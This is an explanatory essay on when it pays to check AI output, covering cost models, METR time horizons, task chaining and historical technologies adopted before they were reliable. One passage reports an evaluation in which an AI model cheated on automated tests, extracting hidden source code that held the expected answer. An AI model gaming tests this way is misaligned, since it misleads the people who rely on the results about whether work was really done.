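Checking an AI system's output may not be worthwhile when errors are cheap, even if the system is wrong almost half the time. But a firm that loses $5,000 on each error should not use the AI at all until it is right about 97% of the time.

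Crossing the limit can increase the number of errors that take effect. At 95% accuracy and a loss of $500 per error, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and the employee catches 35, leaving 15. If accuracy rises to 96%, the firm saves money by ending the checks, and its average cost falls from $24.60 to $21. But all 40 errors then get through, almost three times as many as before. Without checks, the system would need 98.5% accuracy to bring errors back down to 15 per 1,000 tasks.

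Ending the checks makes financial sense for the firm but is bad for whoever suffers from the errors. If customers bear $300 of each $500 loss, the firm counts only the other $200 and stops checking at about 86% accuracy. It also loses its main way of measuring the system's accuracy, *p*. A software update or a new kind of customer could then lower the accuracy to 90% without anyone noticing, so a firm may have good reason to keep checking a small random sample even when each check costs more than it saves.

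*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from a more general model, in which the human can also make errors. In the model, a worker chooses how many tasks to give to the AI and how much effort to put into checking the results. Extra effort catches more errors, but each additional unit catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so it shrinks as the AI improves.

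The worker in this model also changes behaviour abruptly. If giving one task to the AI is worthwhile, giving it every similar task is too, so the best choice is nearly always all or nothing. A slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to do every task by hand and the other to give them all to the AI. A manager who expects supervision to weaken gradually may therefore get no warning before it stops.

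The worker and the employer may also disagree about when to stop checking. In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, so the worker has less reason to check than the employer would like. As a result, giving AI to workers who are poor at spotting errors can make their work less valuable to the employer, even when those workers are neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI's accuracy. The numbers are illustrative, and real workers don't calculate so exactly. But the result suggests that training and reminders will achieve little if an employee does all the checking and bears only part of the loss from a missed error.

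### Handing difficult cases to a person

So far the firm has treated every task alike. It can often do better with a *reject option*, a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person and leaves the rest to the system.

If the firm lets the system's answer stand, it loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, where *p* is now the chance that this particular answer is right. Giving the case to a person costs *h*. The firm should therefore accept an answer only if *p* is above 1 − *h*/*L*, which is 88% for a loss of $500 and 94% for a loss of $1,000.

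Suppose that the system with 80% accuracy is right on 98% of the easy cases, which make up 60% of the total, and on 53% of the hard ones. If it can separate the easy cases from the hard ones, the firm can accept its answers on the easy cases unchecked and have staff do the hard cases by hand. With a loss of $500, the average cost is $1 for the AI, $6 for errors and $24 for staff, or $31 in all, compared with $53.40 for checking every answer. With a loss of $1,000, checking everything cost more than not using the AI, but the reject option brings the average down to $37.

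In the 1990s, banks used systems that read some cheques automatically and sent the rest to human operators. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) describes one of them. Banks considered a cheque reader economically viable if it could read half of all cheques with an error rate of no more than 1% and reject the other half. On a test set of 646 business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. The previous system had read 68% correctly, rejected 31% and also got 1% wrong, so the improvement reduced the work left for people while the error rate stayed the same. Banks began using the new system in 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

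The US Postal Service handled addresses that its sorting machines could not read in much the same way. The machine sent a picture of the envelope to a remote encoding centre, where an employee read the address and typed in enough of it for the machine to sort the letter. The Postal Service had 55 of these centres in the late 1990s. As the machines improved, fewer pictures needed a human reader, and only two centres were still open by 2013.

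Both systems became widespread while they still failed on a large share of cases, because they could usually detect their own failures. The Princeton reliability study calls this ability discrimination. Without it, a firm can only accept all of a system's answers or reject all of them. In that study, agents' discrimination improved only on the customer-service tasks, so letting a system decline cases it is likely to get wrong probably works better for handling refunds than for research.

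A cheque reader also has an easier job than an agent because it handles one short, self-contained item at a time, and a clerk can take over a rejected cheque from the beginning. If an agent becomes unsure halfway through a long task, a person may have to understand several hours of its work before they can continue.

### How errors add up in long tasks

Small error rates add up quickly when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the result, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete the task 99% of the time, the system would need a success rate of about 99.99% on each step.

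The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents might behave like this, with a constant chance of failing in each minute of work (measured by how long a person would take). Their chance of success would then fall exponentially with the length of the task. If an agent completes tasks of length *T* half the time, it would complete a task of length *t* with probability 0.5 to the power *t*/*T*. It would therefore be at least 80% reliable only on tasks up to about a third of *T*. For 99% reliability, the limit would be about *T*/69.

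METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects data that can test this. It pays experts to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a curve fitted to the results gives each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it should succeed at a given rate. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

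The horizon at 80% success is less than a third of the horizon at 50%. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The 80% horizon is therefore less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would have made it 44 minutes. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of slightly more than a fifth.

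The simple model of a constant failure rate does not fit the results of repeated attempts. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, nearly all of these tasks should have had mixed results. Even on the shortest of them, GPT-5 would have had only about a 6% chance of succeeding on all six of the attempts METR normally makes.

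Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from tasks it could not do at all, rather than from chance errors. This is better for an employer than random failure, because staff can learn which tasks to do themselves. However, a firm also gains less from rerunning the agent after a failure, since another attempt helps only on tasks where results vary.

Time horizons have become much longer since GPT-5. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is its 50% horizon, meaning it succeeds on half of tasks that long, a constant failure rate would make it 80% reliable on tasks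 of about 13 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about 35 minutes. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be closer to seven hours. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons because that would require many more short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar pace to the others.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

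There is another reason to doubt the ratio between the two horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies within this range, so a small change in its success rate could have changed that figure a lot.

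### Real work and uneven ability

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, but ordinary work often has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

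Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. If OpenAI's agents had a constant failure rate, their 46% success on the longer tasks would imply 80% success at somewhere between 35 and 70 minutes. Real work therefore seems to contain many short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or missing background. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

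Agents' success at OpenAI also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for running models. With a detection rate of 70% and a loss of $500, the formula gives an average cost of $55 at a 79% success rate and $159 at a 25% success rate. A firm with these costs and equal amounts of both kinds of work would lose heavily if it used the agent for everything, but would save a little if it used the agent only for monitoring.

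*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses what this unevenness means for organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. A benchmark's mix of tasks differs from each organisation's. If a type of task makes up a share *b* of the benchmark and a share *w* of the organisation's work, and the system's average loss on it is *l*, then the organisation's average loss equals the benchmark's plus the sum of (*w* − *b*)*l* over all types of task. The organisation's loss is higher when its work contains a larger share of the tasks that the system does badly than the benchmark does.

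A firm can't fix this by waiting for a better average score, because the improvement may come in tasks it rarely needs. Gans argues that organisations should study their own mix of tasks before committing, and that suppliers should publish results for each category of task. A firm that knew where a system was weak could also concentrate its checking there. Epoch AI, a research group, did something like the study Gans recommends, using work from its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on this work, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

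### Jobs made of connected tasks

The cost formula also treats each task as separate, but most products depend on several tasks going well. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They model a product's quality by multiplying together the qualities of its tasks. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.99, the product's quality is 0.90. If a machine does one of them at a quality of 0.8, the product's quality drops to 0.73, and good work on the other nine tasks is worth less.

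Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. A machine that does its task worse than the worker did may therefore still improve the product, if the other tasks improve enough. In the example above, the other nine tasks have no room to improve, but if the worker had been rushing them at a quality of 0.9, improving them might make up for the machine's lower quality.

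Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a group of tasks may be worth automating together even when none is worth automating alone. AI can therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on how a firm works, until the firm changes many tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because the tasks left to them become bottlenecks that determine the value of everything else.

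The need to check AI's work is another reason to automate tasks in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who chooses a business question, collects data, analyses it, writes a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could have AI do the three middle steps and check each result, or let AI carry its output from one step to the next and check only the final report. Adding a step to such a chain makes it more likely to fail but doesn't increase the amount of checking.

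For example, take the costs used earlier: each of the three steps costs $60 by hand, $1 by AI and $14 to check. Suppose that checking is perfect and that a person redoes all three steps if the chain fails. With 95% accuracy on each step, separate checks bring the total to $54, while a single check at the end brings it to about $43. With 80% accuracy, separate checks are cheaper, at $81 against $105. The two methods cost the same at about 91%. Above that accuracy, the firm drops two of its three checks, though it would still check each step if the steps were separate jobs.

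In the model, a firm can also give the AI a step that a person would do better, contrary to the usual economic logic that each step goes to whoever does it best. A person may be better than the AI at collecting data, for example, but using one would break the chain of AI steps and require an extra handover. If the AI is reliable enough, the firm leaves the whole sequence to it.

Demirer and colleagues tested these predictions with data on which tasks in each occupation people use AI for. They found that the steps AI does tend to be next to one another, and that AI is more likely to do a step in occupations where it also does the neighbouring steps. Where the steps suited to AI are scattered, people use it for fewer of them. For example, a lecturer can hand over the research, slides and examples for a class in one block, but a tutor has to respond to the student between steps. The researchers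 used a language model to put each occupation's steps in order, so the evidence depends partly on how accurate that order is.

A longer chain may cost more to check than the example assumes. A reader may spot a badly written conclusion in the final report but miss that the AI collected data for the wrong year, since the charts would look normal. To find that error, the reader would have to go back through the steps that the AI was supposed to handle. If the firm checks only the report, it will probably catch a smaller share of errors as the chain gets longer, and the savings in the example would shrink or disappear.

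### The burden of checking

Checking output also takes mental effort, beyond the minutes spent reading it. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, discusses this *verification burden* in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that the Kansas Press Association republished. People usually know when something they are making is good enough, but checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so they have no obvious point to stop. Finding one error also means correcting the work and checking it again.

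Feigh cites research showing that people are less likely to fix an error they have noticed if fixing it takes more work. The formula assumes that the employee fixes every error they catch, so *d* should be the share of errors that the employee both catches and fixes. Checking is also discouraging, because hours of it may find nothing wrong.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes people who did so only once and people whose task hardly needed checking. The figure alone doesn't prove that employees are careless, because skipping the check can be the best choice when errors do little harm, as the table above shows.

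Users may also misjudge whether AI is saving them time. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The developers used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is probably out of date. Their misjudgement is a more lasting concern, because many surveys of AI's benefits ask people to estimate how much time they save.

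Even accurate estimates can miss work that someone else has to do. An employee may save time by sending on an unchecked report that a colleague then has to correct. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a September 2025 survey in which 40% of 1,150 US employees had received polished but useless AI-generated work in the previous month. *AI Debt*, a 2026 preprint, argues that organisations should therefore measure savings across a whole workflow instead of asking each user. In the formula, *c* and *L* should include other people's losses as well as the user's.

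Automatic checks could remove much of the burden. A programmer can run a set of tests in seconds, which makes *c* almost zero. Developers can also use such tests to train AI by trial and error, so AI has improved fastest in areas like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is thus often least reliable where checking takes the most expertise, so a firm that tries it first on easily checked work may overestimate what it will save elsewhere.

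Automatic tests can fail too, if the AI learns to pass them without doing the work. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A firm that relied on the test result would have counted this as a success. The test would have cost almost nothing to run, but it would have caught no failures of this kind.

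If testing stays slow, producing ideas faster mainly adds to the list of untested ones. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a month will still run ten, however many hypotheses an AI system suggests. The longer list may still be useful if it lets the scientists choose better hypotheses to test.

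## Did earlier technologies spread before they were reliable?

Several technologies spread widely while they were still killing people or giving wrong answers. In the 19th century, Americans travelled on steamboats whose boilers often exploded. More recently, hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis-prediction tool that missed most cases. But errors have also halted technologies, including early machine translation and the first jet airliner.

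### Steamboats

Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, tells the history of high-pressure steam engines in a 1992 essay, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure. Higher pressure would have given more power at lower cost, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. Watt's warnings and some well-publicised accidents slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England, but it became the standard on the Mississippi and the other western rivers of the United States.

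Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* cites a calculation that 41% of all steamboats built by 1826 had sunk or been destroyed. Boiler explosions caused only some of these losses, but they frightened people most. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 that killed 2,562 people.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. The table adds up its annual figures for three five-year periods, counting both passengers and crew.

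| Period | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 0.20 |
| 1848–52 | 8,493 | 69 | 899 | 0.11 |
| 1856–60 | 13,706 | 25 | 402 | 0.03 |

Travel grew about 19-fold between the first two periods, while the death rate per mile fell by almost half, so ten times as many people died. A technology can therefore become more reliable and still cause more total harm if its use grows faster than its failure rate falls.

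Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time. As the water level dropped, the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Boat owners solved this problem with the "doctor pump", which kept working while the boat was docked and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

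The victims could do little to protect themselves. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a bill on boiler safety, said he had never had an accident because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order. Few passengers could have judged the answer, and even engineers often didn't know why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. In the 1830s, federally funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

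In April 1838, an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and Congress soon passed the first federal safety regulation. The law barred anyone with an interest in manufacturing boilers or steam engines from becoming an inspector, but boat owners paid inspectors $5 for each inspection, and there was no standard for a boiler to meet. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

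A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. The law also required each boat to have a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it.

Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile averaged little more than a third of the rate they projected from the earlier trend. The doctor pump and better water gauges arrived at about the same time, so the law may not explain the whole drop. The economists also dispute an influential 1966 account by the historian John Burke, in which the unregulated system failed until the government stepped in. They argue that the boats were becoming safer long before 1852 because boilermakers and mechanics made many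 small improvements. The table partly supports both accounts. The death rate fell without effective regulation, but almost 900 people died in the five years before it took hold.

The accident records are also poor. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the death toll from explosions in the eight months before the law at more than 700. Langlois and colleagues count 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. Accidents on other waters may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

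The 1852 law did not cover boilers in factories and locomotives. Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the late 19th century, and by 1905 it had 14 deaths a year from boiler explosions, compared with 383 in the United States. The comparison doesn't account for the number of boilers in each country, but such a large gap suggests that the United States could have prevented many of its deaths with existing methods.

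### Motor cars

Americans registered about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900, 9 million in 1920 and almost 27 million in 1930. During the 1920s, annual road deaths rose from about 12,000 to more than 30,000. Many of the dead were pedestrians, who, unlike drivers and passengers, had not chosen to travel by car.

In the mid-1920s, about 18 people died for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled, according to the National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. The rate had fallen to 5.5 by 1967 and 2.6 by 1987. Most of this improvement came before 1968, when the first federal safety standards for new cars began to take effect. Better brakes, tyres and roads helped, as did traffic lights and driving tests, many of which state and local governments had introduced.

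Car use grew enormously long before cars became safe by modern standards, but a 1920s car was reliable in the sense that it usually got its owner to the destination. Even at 18 deaths per 100 million miles, someone who drove 5,000 miles a year would have been in a fatal accident about once in 1,000 years. The spread of early cars is therefore better evidence that people will accept a small risk of a terrible outcome than that they will accept a machine that often fails at its job.

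### Software for reading mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that might be cancer. A radiologist then decides whether each mark needs further tests. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists still used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in the United States.

In 2002, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD). By 2008, radiologists used the software for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) shows that the number of these mammograms read with CAD rose by 91% between 2004 and 2008, while the total number of screening mammograms rose by only 2%.

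The early evidence for CAD came mostly from laboratory tests of whether it could mark known cancers on selected images. In practice, it also marked many harmless spots. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes an optimistic case in which CAD finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. For this to help, radiologists would have to act on that one mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

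A large 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, examined computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics. When seven clinics introduced the software, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers they found hardly changed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) describes a conflicting study, led by a researcher named Gromet, in which CAD helped a single radiologist find more cancers with only slightly more women called back for more tests.

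Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, and they cleared about the same share of healthy women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, detection was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This comparison is less certain, because it involves a subgroup and these radiologists read relatively few mammograms without CAD. When using CAD, they may have overlooked cancers that the software failed to mark.

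CAD may still have been useful as a replacement for a second radiologist. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that in a trial of 31,057 women, one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it. The software's value thus depended on whether it replaced a second reader. American clinics rarely use a second reader, and they mostly added CAD to the work of a single radiologist.

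Patients were harmed by unnecessary tests and possibly by missed cancers, while insurers and taxpayers paid more than $400 million a year for the software. The unfavourable studies did little to reduce its use. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of US clinics with digital mammography had CAD in 2008, and 92.3% had it in 2016. MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017) suggests a legal reason. CAD may have become part of the standard of care that courts expect, so a clinic that dropped it might find it harder to defend itself after missing a cancer.

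Fenton (2015) argued in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* that Medicare should stop paying for the software. In 2017, the American Medical Association introduced billing codes that covered mammography with or without CAD (Aubry and Verhovshek, *CPT 2017 Updates Mammography Codes, but CMS Does Not*). Under these codes, a clinic earned nothing extra for using CAD.

Newer AI systems, which learn from large collections of mammograms, have since done much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. In one group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

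Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. False positives did not increase. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the radiologists had probably missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but the lower rate could be due to chance.

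This evidence came more than 20 years after CAD was approved. The improvement came from a different technology and a better way of dividing the work. Heavy use had not made the older software accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, built a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the risk was high. Hospitals that already used Epic's records could turn on the model with little extra work, and hundreds did.

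In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it would have raised an alert for 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with sepsis from those without. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged some patients whom doctors had not treated in time, but these were only 7% of all sepsis cases.

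Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this let the model use information from the future during testing. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for sepsis already suspects it, so the tests could count a prediction as correct even if it came too late to be useful.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records first. Training this way should make the model suit a hospital's patients better, but each hospital then has to test its own version.

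Narayanan and Kapoor use the Epic model to explain why AI spreads slowly in dangerous work. But hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before Wong's team showed how badly it could perform, which suggests the opposite. Safety concerns can slow adoption only if somebody knows about the errors, and here the supplier had published reassuring figures.

### Machine translation

In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. The US government, which wanted to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade. In 1964, the agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess its progress.

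ALPAC's 1966 report compared the full cost of usable human and machine translations, including the work of correcting the computer's output. It concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. A physicist who had tried correcting machine translations told the committee that it took him at least as long as translating from scratch. The committee also found no shortage of human translators.

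Machine translation failed Narayanan's test because checking its output was no quicker than translating the text by hand, and the US government stopped funding most research on it for years.

Machine translation stayed in use where errors mattered less or the language was simpler. The US Air Force kept using it to scan Russian documents. In 1977, Canada began using Météo to translate weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. Free online translation arrived in the late 1990s, and by 2016 more than 500 million people used Google Translate.

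Most early users of online machine translation did not correct its output. They wanted to know roughly what a web page said and would not have paid a translator. Their alternative was usually no translation, so even a poor one helped. Machine translation therefore became popular again before it was good enough for the work that ALPAC had assessed. Its accuracy later improved greatly as developers replaced hand-written rules with systems that learned from existing translations, first with statistical methods and then with neural networks.

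### The de Havilland Comet

The British-built Comet became the first jet airliner in commercial service in May 1952. It flew much faster and more smoothly than propeller aircraft, and airlines around the world ordered it. In January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets, and the manufacturer made dozens of changes. Flights resumed in March, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

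Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The metal cracked from fatigue at a point where stress was much higher than the designers had calculated. The Comet that broke up near Elba had made about 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one near Naples about 900. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, just before the larger Boeing 707, but airlines bought far more 707s.

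The accidents stopped one aircraft model but interrupted jet travel only briefly. Manufacturers everywhere learned from the investigation, and within a few years jets were replacing propeller aircraft on long routes. Boeing benefited from the findings without having suffered the accidents, so de Havilland gained no lasting advantage from being first to use an unreliable technology.

### Why some spread and others stalled

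The table compares the cases at the time when people were deciding whether to use each technology.

| Technology | Main gain | Who could see the errors | Who bore most of the harm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Fast travel upstream | Everyone | Passengers and crew | Much slower boats |
| Motor cars | Travel at any time, from door to door | Everyone | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Horses, trams and trains |
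| Mammography software | Extra income for clinics | Researchers with cancer records | Patients and insurers | A radiologist without software |
| Epic sepsis model | The promise of earlier warnings | Researchers with patient records | Patients | Staff's own judgement |
| Machine translation in 1966 | Little, after corrections | Editors and readers | The government that paid for it | Human translators |
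| Comet | Much faster flights | Everyone | Passengers and crew | Propeller aircraft |

A large gain helps explain why people tolerated steamboats and cars, but it can't explain the spread of mammography software, which brought American patients no clear benefit. Clinics gained from the software, and they decided whether to use it. The government paid for both machine translation systems and the corrections to their output, so it had a reason to compare the full cost with that of the alternative.

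Public disasters do not always stop a technology from spreading either. The explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* killed almost three times as many people as the two Comet break-ups combined, yet travel on the western rivers rose by 19% the following year. In a dissertation on steam disasters, Kuenker argues that Americans adapted to the dangers of steamboats and trains while relying on them more and more.

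The Comet was different partly because it was easy to replace. Airlines had only a few and could go back to slower propeller aircraft. Without steamboats, much of the American interior would have lost its main form of transport. Britain also had an authority that could ground every Comet at once, whereas no US agency in 1838 could do the same to steamboats.

In these cases, errors stopped a technology when the people who could stop it knew about the errors, had an acceptable alternative, and stood to lose by continuing. The British government stood to lose because the public would have blamed it for another Comet crash. Clinics with mammography software also had an alternative, but they had little to gain from switching to it. Six hand-picked cases can't prove this rule, though it fits the cheque readers and postal sorting machines of the same period, whose owners knew how often they failed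 and had staff to take over.

### What history can't show

People remember technologies that succeeded far better than those that failed. This *survivorship bias* makes early unreliability seem like less of an obstacle to adoption than it was. In a hypothetical group of 200 new technologies, 160 are unreliable at first and 40 are reliable. If 16 of the unreliable ones and 12 of the reliable ones spread, the rates are 10% and 30%. Yet 57% of the successful technologies (16 out of 28) started out unreliable, so a historian who studied only the successes might wrongly conclude that early unreliability hardly matters.

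These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones without a complete list of failed technologies, which doesn't exist. The two stalled cases above don't solve the problem, because machine translation and jet airliners both succeeded later. A fairer sample would include many products that disappeared after a few months and left almost no record.

Steamboats and cars show that a technology can spread before it is reliable, and one example is enough to prove this. But because of survivorship bias, they can't be used to estimate how likely a given unreliable technology is to succeed. The same bias can make it seem that reliability always comes in time. Cars became safer over decades of heavy use, but American clinics used the older mammography software for well over a decade without evidence that it was becoming more helpful.

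Some machine failures are also easier to notice than others. When a boiler explodes, everyone nearby knows, and survivors, newspapers and insurers have reasons to record it. Langlois and colleagues could still reconstruct an accident rate 150 years later. Self-driving car crashes are similarly hard to hide. But when a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, the patient gets sicker, as many patients do, and the hospital learns of the error only if someone later compares the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. Computer systems that produced false accusations were also hard to challenge, because their wrong answers looked like ordinary records.

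To measure the accuracy of mammography software, researchers had to link records from five regional registries to cancer diagnoses up to a year later. Most uses of AI have no comparable records. Users may never trace a bad decision back to a chatbot's wrong answer, so developers and regulators lack the kind of accident count that drove improvements in boilers and cars.

Visible failures don't guarantee quick improvement. Steamboats had been exploding for more than 30 years when Congress passed an effective law. Leveson pointed out that early safety valves, and plugs meant to melt before a boiler overheated, failed to stop the rise in explosions. Engineers did not yet understand what happened inside a boiler, and crews disabled the devices to get more work done. She warned that software developers were repeating the mistake by adopting safety methods without testing whether they worked. For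 example, makers of aircraft systems had separate teams write several versions of a program and used the majority answer, although experiments had cast doubt on whether the versions would fail independently. Leveson also criticised engineers who trusted software enough to remove hardware safeguards, as the designers of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had done. The machine gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 before the manufacturer put hardware protection back.

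## Why do people miss more errors when automation is mostly reliable?

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, but people tend to catch a smaller share when the machine rarely makes any. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate and the stakes call for. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. A lower detection rate does not always mean more errors get through, because a more reliable machine makes fewer of them.

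### Bainbridge's ironies

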